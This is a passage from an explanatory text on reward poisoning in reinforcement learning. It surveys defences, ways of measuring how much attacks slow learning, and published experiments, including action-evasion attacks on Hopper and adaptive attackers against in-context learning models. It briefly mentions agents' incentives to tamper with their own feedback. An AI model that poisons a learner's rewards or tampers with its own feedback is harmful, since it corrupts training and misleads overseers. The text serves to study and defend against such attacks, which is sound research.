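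Everitt and colleagues favour careful human evaluations made in a controlled setting, such as a laboratory, and stories that describe what people value. Watching a person act is less reliable, because the agent learns mostly about states near its current one. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea for agents that can influence all of their feedback. It combined a supervisor's approval with a decoupled way of collecting it, which removed the incentive to tamper for a natural class of corruptions. The method also worked in complex 3D environments.

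An agent without a second source can limit its losses by choosing at random among several good options. Everitt and colleagues study a quantilising agent, which visits every state and then picks one at random from those with the highest readings. Suppose there are 100 states, at most one is corrupt, and the ten highest readings are all at least 0.9. If the agent picks one of those ten, its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even if one of them is the corrupt state and has a true reward of 0. An agent that always chose the highest reading might get no true reward. Epsilon-greedy exploration doesn't give this protection, because the agent still chooses the highest estimate most of the time. Quantilising also helps the delivery robot little, because it has only two sensible routes.

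### Reasoning backwards from the attack

The altered rewards may contain clues about the original ones. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker who wants to make a target policy look better than every other policy by a certain margin. The attacker can alter the whole reward table but keeps the sum of squared changes as small as possible. The agent sees the altered table and knows the transition probabilities.

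Such an attacker changes the rewards no more than it needs to, so if a rival policy trails the apparent best by exactly the margin, the attacker may have tampered with the rewards. The agent works out every original reward table that the attacker could have turned into the one it sees, then chooses the policy whose worst return across those tables is highest.

A robot has a single choice between two roads, with reward readings of 0.5 for the high road and 0.6 for the low road, and the attacker's margin is 0.1. The smallest successful attack lowers one reward and raises the other by the same amount, so the true rewards could be 0.5 + α and 0.6 − α for any α of zero or more. Always taking the low road could therefore earn very little, and always taking the high road guarantees only 0.5. Tossing a coin earns 0.55 on average whatever the attacker did, because α cancels out. If the true rewards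 are 0.9 and 0.2, the coin still earns 0.55 on average, while a robot that trusts the readings earns 0.2.

Banihashem and colleagues proved that the defended policy's return is always at least as high under the true rewards as under the altered ones. In simulations on a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, the defended agent did much better than the attacker's target policy whenever it assumed a large enough margin between that policy and its rivals. Random noise added after the attack weakened the defence, because the rivals were then no longer behind the target policy by exactly the margin.

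If the robot assumes that the margin is at most 0.05, it treats a lead of 0.1 as genuine and takes the low road, as the attacker intended. If it assumes a margin of up to 0.1 and nobody has attacked, it picks a road by coin toss and earns 0.55 instead of 0.6. An attacker who knows what the agent assumes can defeat the defence by choosing a larger margin, though this requires larger changes to the rewards.

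The guarantee also fails against an attacker who can alter only one entry. That attacker might have raised the low road's reward from 0 to 0.6 and left the high road alone, in which case the coin earns 0.25 on average instead of 0.55. A robot that knows that at most one entry is false, and that the attacker wants it on the low road, should always take the high road. That reading is either true or too low, so the robot earns at least 0.5. (This adaptation is a worked example and not part of the published method.)

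### What resistance costs when nobody attacks

The remaining choice is between a learner that assumes stable rewards and one that allows them to change. Yu and Sra (2019), in *Efficient Policy Learning for Non-Stationary MDPs under Adversarial Manipulation*, designed a learner for tasks whose rewards may differ in every episode. It treats the choice of action in each state at each step as a separate bandit problem, and solves each one with a method built for changing rewards. This kind of method always chooses at random, giving higher probabilities to actions that have done well. It also divides each observed reward by the probability of the action that produced it, so that it doesn't undervalue actions it seldom tries.

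The regret of Yu and Sra's learner grows as √T over T steps. They note that the regret of some learners for unchanging tasks grows only as ln T, with a constant that depends on the task, though in the worst case it is also about √T. Suppose the regret after K episodes is 3√K for a resistant learner and 30 ln K for a fast one. The resistant learner needs 10,000 episodes to bring its average regret per episode down to 0.03, and the fast one needs about 9,100. To reach 0.003, the resistant learner needs a million episodes and the fast one about 117,000.

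Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the attacker. Against a fixed attacker, the resistant learner has no advantage, because the altered rewards stay the same in every episode. A per-episode attacker violates the fast learner's assumption that average rewards are stable. The resistant learner's guarantee still holds, but Yu and Sra measure regret with the altered rewards, so the extra loss of up to Δ per episode worked out earlier still applies. When the total corruption is small, Wei and colleagues' learner largely avoids the trade-off.

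Yu and Sra state their bound for tasks whose transitions also change. Schlisselberg and colleagues' bounds for tasks with changing transitions grow exponentially with the number of adversarial steps, so it is safer to rely on the √T rate only where the transitions stay fixed.

### Matching the defence to the attacker

| Attacker | Defence | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One-off corruption | Average all readings, or take the median if rewards have no noise, and keep exploring | A false first reading can lock an optimistic learner out of the best action |
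| A small share of false readings, spread at random over all entries | Robust Q-learning, preferably with batches | A lasting error proportional to √ε if rewards are noisy, and a need for many readings |
| Many false readings, but a limited total C | A learner with regret of about √K + C | No useful guarantee if C keeps growing in proportion to K |
| Fixed attacker, change below the flip threshold | A fast learner with strong exploration | Very long delays close to the threshold |
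| Fixed attacker, change above the flip threshold | A second source of information about the reward | The attacker may control that source too |
| One false state among many good ones, with no second source | Random choice among the states with the highest readings | Some loss of reward even without an attack |
| Smallest change to the whole table that forces a policy | The worst-case policy of Banihashem and colleagues | No protection if the agent underestimates the margin, and no guarantee if the attacker alters only one entry |
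| Per-episode attacker who chooses before seeing the agent's action | A learner built for changing rewards | Slower learning, and a loss of up to Δ per episode that may never end |
| Per-episode attacker who sees the agent's action first | A second source of information about every reward in reach | Without one, a loss that can approach 2Δ per episode |

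## Measuring the slowdown in experiments

Experiments can test a calculated slowdown, and they are the only way to find the slowdown when the transition probabilities are unknown or the learner is too complex to analyse. A small simulated task is the easiest place to start, because the experimenter knows every true reward and can repeat the training as often as needed.

### A test procedure

1. Choose the learning-time standard, such as average regret below 0.03, and a cap on the length of each run.
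2. Train the agent without an attack to get the baseline learning time.
3. Raise one reward entry by Δ and train again, then do the same with a cut of Δ. Repeat this for every entry.
4. Let the attacker choose a new entry in each episode.
5. Compare the measured slowdowns with the calculated ones.

The tolerance in step 1 should be smaller than the reward lost by following the next-best policy, but larger than the reward the agent loses by exploring. The experimenter should fix it before the first run, because it is easy to choose a measure afterwards that makes an attack or a defence look good.

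In a task with 25 states and 4 actions, step 3 alters each of 100 entries in 2 directions, for a total of 200 alterations. Training is partly random, so each alteration needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random draws. With 30 seeds, the alterations require 6,000 runs, and the baseline requires 30 more. If the cap is 10,000 episodes of 100 steps, the 6,000 runs take at most 6 billion steps. A program that simulates a million steps per second would finish them in under two hours. If each run took an hour, as it may with a neural network, they would take 250 days on one machine.

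Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest using the same random seeds for both conditions in a comparison. A lucky seed then tends to help both the clean run and the attacked run, so fewer runs are needed to detect a difference.

They also recommend counting steps instead of episodes, because one episode can contain thousands of steps. In the corridor where the agent can turn back, an episode ends only at the goal, so the agent always reaches the goal in its first episode. An episode count therefore shows no delay in first reaching the goal, even though the false reward can multiply the number of steps needed by about 97,000.

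Cutting episodes short can also hide the effect of an attack. Patterson and colleagues tested one learner on Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car has to climb a hill. The learner's scores were higher and varied less when they cut episodes off after 200 steps instead of 10,000, because a cut-off returns a stuck agent to the start. An attack that works by getting the agent stuck would therefore look weaker under the shorter limit.

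In step 4, the attacker can choose any of the 200 alterations, or none, in each episode. Over 50 episodes, these 201 options make about 10^115 possible sequences, so the experimenter has to try a few promising rules. One is to falsify whichever entry in a set the agent is about to visit. Another is to wait until the agent is about to correct itself. A third, from *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS*, is to reverse the reward's sign whenever the agent has been doing well. The largest slowdown found this way is a lower limit on what the best attacker could cause. A per-episode attacker could also repeat the worst fixed alteration, so if none of the rules does at least as much harm as that, the search has missed a more harmful attack.

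For step 5, trying the program first on a task with a known answer helps. In the corridor where the agent can stop, the first success should take an average of 32 episodes without an attack and 303 with one. These waits vary so much between runs that, with 30 independent seeds, the measured ratio of the two averages will typically be wrong by about a quarter. Reducing this error to 5% takes about 800 seeds.

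If a measured slowdown differs from the calculated one, the flip threshold helps to explain why.

| Size of the change | What the experiment shows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Below the flip threshold | A slowdown close to the gap-squared rule | The attack makes the policies harder to tell apart |
| Below the flip threshold | A much larger slowdown, or runs that reach the cap | The false reward has stopped the agent from exploring |
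| Above the flip threshold | No run meets the standard | Derailment |
| Above the flip threshold | Some runs meet the standard | The tolerance is too lenient, or the agent has not yet learned the false reward |

### Runs that never learn

Some attacked runs will reach the cap without meeting the standard. Leaving them out of the average removes the runs the attack harmed most. For example, suppose the agent needs 100 episodes without an attack. Under attack, 20 of 30 runs learn in 200 episodes each, and the other 10 reach the cap of 10,000 episodes.

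| Treatment of the ten failed runs | Average learning time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 200 | 2 |
| Count each as 10,000 episodes | 3,467 | 35 |
| Divide all episodes by the number of successful runs | 5,200 | 52 |
| Count each as ten times the cap | 33,467 | 335 |

Researchers who measure how long programs take to solve hard problems must also decide how to treat runs that hit a time limit. Such runs produced between 11% and 38% of the data in the experiments of *Efficient Benchmarking of Algorithm Configuration Procedures via Model-Based Surrogates* (2017), which warns that discarding them can cause considerable bias. *Algorithm Runtime Prediction* (2012) notes that counting them as finished at the limit also makes times look too short, because the limit is only a lower bound on the time needed.

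The third method comes from *COCO* (2016), a guide to assessing optimisation programs. It estimates the total time to get one success, restarting whenever a run reaches the cap without succeeding. *Machine Learning for Online Algorithm Selection under Censored Feedback* (2021) describes the fourth method, a common penalty score.

The last three averages depend on the cap. If the cap were 100,000 episodes, each would be almost ten times as large. If the attack permanently stopped the ten failed runs from learning, the true average is infinite. It is clearer to report that two-thirds of the runs learned before the cap and that the median learning time was 200 episodes. The median doesn't depend on the cap as long as more than half of the runs learn before reaching it.

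A small number of runs can miss rare failures. When Patterson and colleagues trained the neural-network learner DQN on a simple navigation task, about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include no such failures about 60% of the time, and a set of 30 would include none 21% of the time. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of seeds for an acceptable risk of error.

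Patterson and colleagues also caution against averaging only the middle half of the runs, a common way to reduce the influence of outliers. An attack that made one run in five fail would barely change that average.

### Reporting the worst entry

Picking the largest of 200 measured slowdowns exaggerates the damage, because an alteration can rank first partly through unlucky seeds. Suppose the learning time averages 100 episodes with a standard deviation of 50, and none of the 200 alterations has any effect. With 30 independent seeds for each alteration, a measured average is typically off by about 9 episodes, but the highest of the 200 will be around 125. The experimenter would then report a slowdown of about 1.25 when the true value is 1.

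Patterson and colleagues measured the same bias in the search for a learner's best settings. They repeated the search 1,000 times, and about 96% of the searches overstated the average performance of the winning settings.

The remedy is to rerun the alteration that looked worst with fresh seeds and report only the new result. That result is an unbiased estimate of the chosen alteration's effect, but it may still understate the worst case if chance made a more harmful alteration look milder in the first round. Retesting the ten that looked worst, with 100 fresh seeds each, makes missing the worst one less likely but takes another 1,000 runs.

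### Scoring by the true reward

Training programs often plot the reward that the agent reads, which is the false one during an attack. If the attacker raises the low road's reading to 1, the delivery robot's curve will climb to 1, above the 0.9 that the best policy can earn, while its true return is 0.6. If the attacker instead cuts the high road's reading by 0.2, a robot that has learned the best policy appears to earn only 0.7 and may never seem to meet the standard. In a simulation, the experimenter can avoid both errors by recording the true reward separately.

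### Flipping the reward for reaching a goal

The published experiment closest to this test is by Majadas and colleagues. Their attacker could falsify at most one reward per episode, by reversing the sign of a goal's reward. They used 50 random grids, with goals worth 0.25, 0.5 or 1 placed 20 to 25 steps from the start. One move in ten went in the wrong direction, and an episode ended after 500 steps if the agent hadn't reached a goal. Agents that explored on more than 70% of steps behaved almost randomly even without an attack, so the attacker had little learning to damage.

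With a flip probability of p, the expected reading is (1 − 2p) times the true reward, so it reaches zero only at p = 0.5. Yet agents with a fixed amount of exploration already failed at probabilities above 0.4, possibly because they used a constant step size of 0.125. At p = 0.4, the Q-value of an action that always leads to a goal worth 1 fluctuates around 0.2 with a standard deviation of about 0.25. It often falls below zero, and the agent then avoids the goal. If the agent averaged all its readings instead, the Q-value would settle at 0.2.

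Majadas and colleagues also trained epsilon-greedy agents whose exploration fell steadily from fully random to none over 5,000 episodes. With p below 0.3, these agents did nearly as well as without an attack. At 0.3 and 0.4, their policies got worse once exploration had fallen far enough, and from 0.5 upwards they were lost in every episode. These results are closer to what the expected reading predicts. Early in training, random moves probably kept bringing the agents back to the goals, where true readings could correct a bad estimate.

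Majadas and colleagues think agents that explored little held up better because they reached the goals more often and so kept receiving more true rewards than false ones.

Attacking every episode required the fewest false rewards. With a step size of 0.125, six false readings in a row bring a Q-value of 1 below zero. If the attacker flips only 70% of the readings, the true ones undo part of the damage, and the expected Q-value takes ten visits to fall below zero, with an average of seven false readings. At 30%, the expected Q-value never falls below 0.4, so the attacker has to wait for a chance cluster of false readings. A misled agent also stops reaching goals, so the attacker has no more rewards to falsify.

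The experiment showed the same pattern on a larger scale. At p = 0.3, the attacker made more than 1,000 false readings to ruin the policies of the agents that explored most. At p = 0.7, fewer than 400 were enough for agents that mostly followed a learned policy. Attacking every episode took about half as many. The first two numbers come from different groups of agents, so the comparison is rough.

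One false reward per episode can therefore destroy a policy that the agent has learned. But the attacker could falsify the reward at every goal, from whichever side the agent arrived. At p = 1, this amounts to permanently reversing a whole set of reward entries. A fixed attacker who reversed only one of them would leave the agent other ways to reach the same goal. Majadas and colleagues measured performance and the number of attacks, not learning time, so their results don't show how much the attack slows learning.

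### When a weak attack makes a learner look robust

A learner may withstand an attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zeng and Singh, 2022) showed how much the choice of attack matters for agents that use neural networks. Their attacker didn't know the learning method or how the environment worked.

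The simplest attack changes the reward by a fixed amount at random times. Another, called action evasion, generates a random policy and penalises the agent whenever its action is close to the one that policy prescribes. The agent learns to avoid those actions, even when they are the right ones, so the attacker then seldom has to interfere.

The next table gives scores for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with two standard learning methods, SAC and TD3. Each score is the best that any policy reached during training, averaged over ten runs. Without an attack, SAC scored 3,496 and TD3 scored 3,502.

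| Learner | Limit on the share of false rewards | Random times | Action evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.5% | 3,414 | 3,335 |
| SAC | 1% | 3,355 | 2,220 |
| SAC | 2% | 3,492 | 55 |
| TD3 | 0.5% | 3,524 | 2,845 |
| TD3 | 1% | 3,482 | 159 |
| TD3 | 2% | 3,021 | 23 |

Reward changes at random times have little effect because they shift the average of every reward by the same amount. If all episodes are equally long, every policy's average return shifts equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

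Reversing the sign of rewards is also a weak test here, though an earlier study used it to test a learner designed to resist corruption. When Xu and colleagues let this attack falsify 1% of rewards, TD3 still scored 3,157 on Hopper. Someone who tried only this attack might call TD3 robust, but action evasion with the same limit reduced its score to 159. Sign-flipping falsifies every reward it can, so it wastes corruptions when the agent is already behaving as the attacker wants.

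The damage also depends on what the attacker knows. On a simulated swimming robot, the learning algorithm PPO averaged a reward of 30.1 per episode over training without an attack. Action evasion reduced this average to 14.8 when the attacker penalised the actions of a random policy, and to −2.2 when it penalised those of an expert policy.

These experiments don't measure the effect of one altered reward. In Hopper, corrupting 2% of the 600,000 training steps produces 12,000 false rewards. Each could be off by 25, whereas a good policy earns about 4 per step. The attacker could make up to 100 such changes per episode. The robot's position and speed also vary continuously, so it hardly ever returns to exactly the same state, and altering the reward for a single state-action pair would have almost no effect. To run the one-entry test on such a robot, an experimenter would have to define an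 entry as a region of similar states and actions. The scores also show only whether the agent ever found a good policy, not how long it took.

### Attackers that adapt to a model's choices

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* compared attackers that do and don't react to the learner. The attacks happen at test time, so the false rewards affect only the model's list of past actions and rewards, which is emptied before the next task.

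The main tests used bandits with five arms and 500 rounds. Each reading was false with a set probability, so the attacker controlled the false value but not the timing. The non-adaptive attacker added a fixed amount to each arm's readings. The adaptive attacker was a neural network that took the learner's past choices and their true rewards as input. Both were trained to cause as much loss as possible, with a penalty for very large changes.

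The next table shows regret calculated from the true rewards. Thompson sampling is a standard bandit method that usually picks arms in proportion to how likely they are to be best. The other two learners are versions of the same model, which was trained against one kind of attacker. A learner that always picked at random would have a regret of about 167.

| Learner | Share of false readings | No attack | Non-adaptive attacker | Adaptive attacker |
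|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 10% | 9.1 | 27.4 | 91.0 |
| Thompson sampling | 40% | 9.1 | 94.3 | 104.2 |
| Model trained against non-adaptive attackers | 10% | 11.8 | 14.1 | 44.6 |
| Model trained against non-adaptive attackers | 40% | 13.8 | 22.8 | 88.1 |
| Model trained against adaptive attackers | 10% | 16.7 | 19.6 | 21.5 |
| Model trained against adaptive attackers | 40% | 21.3 | 38.0 | 37.1 |

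For Thompson sampling, adapting the attack made the most difference when few readings were false. It more than tripled the regret when 10% were false, but at 40% the adaptive and non-adaptive attackers did similar damage. The adaptive results varied a lot between repeats, with a 95% confidence interval of about 29 either side of the 91.0.

Testing only against non-adaptive attackers can make a model seem more robust than it is. With 40% of readings false, the model trained against non-adaptive attackers had a regret of only 22.8 when tested against the same kind of attacker, but 88.1 against an adaptive one. Training against adaptive attackers reduced regret under adaptive attack to 37.1, but increased it when nobody attacked.

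In a second experiment, on a 5 × 5 grid, one of the attackers was probably weak. With 40% of steps open to attack, Q-learning earned a reward of 224.7 under an attacker trained specifically against it, almost the same as the 225.6 it earned without an attack. An attacker trained against a different learner reduced Q-learning's reward to 198.1. The first attacker had trained for only 5 rounds, compared with 300 for the second, so its failure is poor evidence that Q-learning is robust.

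These attackers could alter the rewards of every arm or grid cell, and the bandit tests measured regret after a fixed 500 rounds, so the results don't show how much one altered reward slows learning either. But one grid example suggests that the flip threshold may not be enough for pretrained models. There were two goals, worth 1 and 2, and the attacker raised the observed reward at the better one to 3. This should do no lasting harm to Q-learning, because it widens the better goal's lead. The pretrained model, whose original training had included no reward of 3, settled in a state with a low reward. After another round of training, the change no longer affected it. The attacker had also altered rewards in nearby cells, so the 3 may not have been the only cause. Still, tests of pretrained models should include alterations that would be harmless according to the flip threshold.
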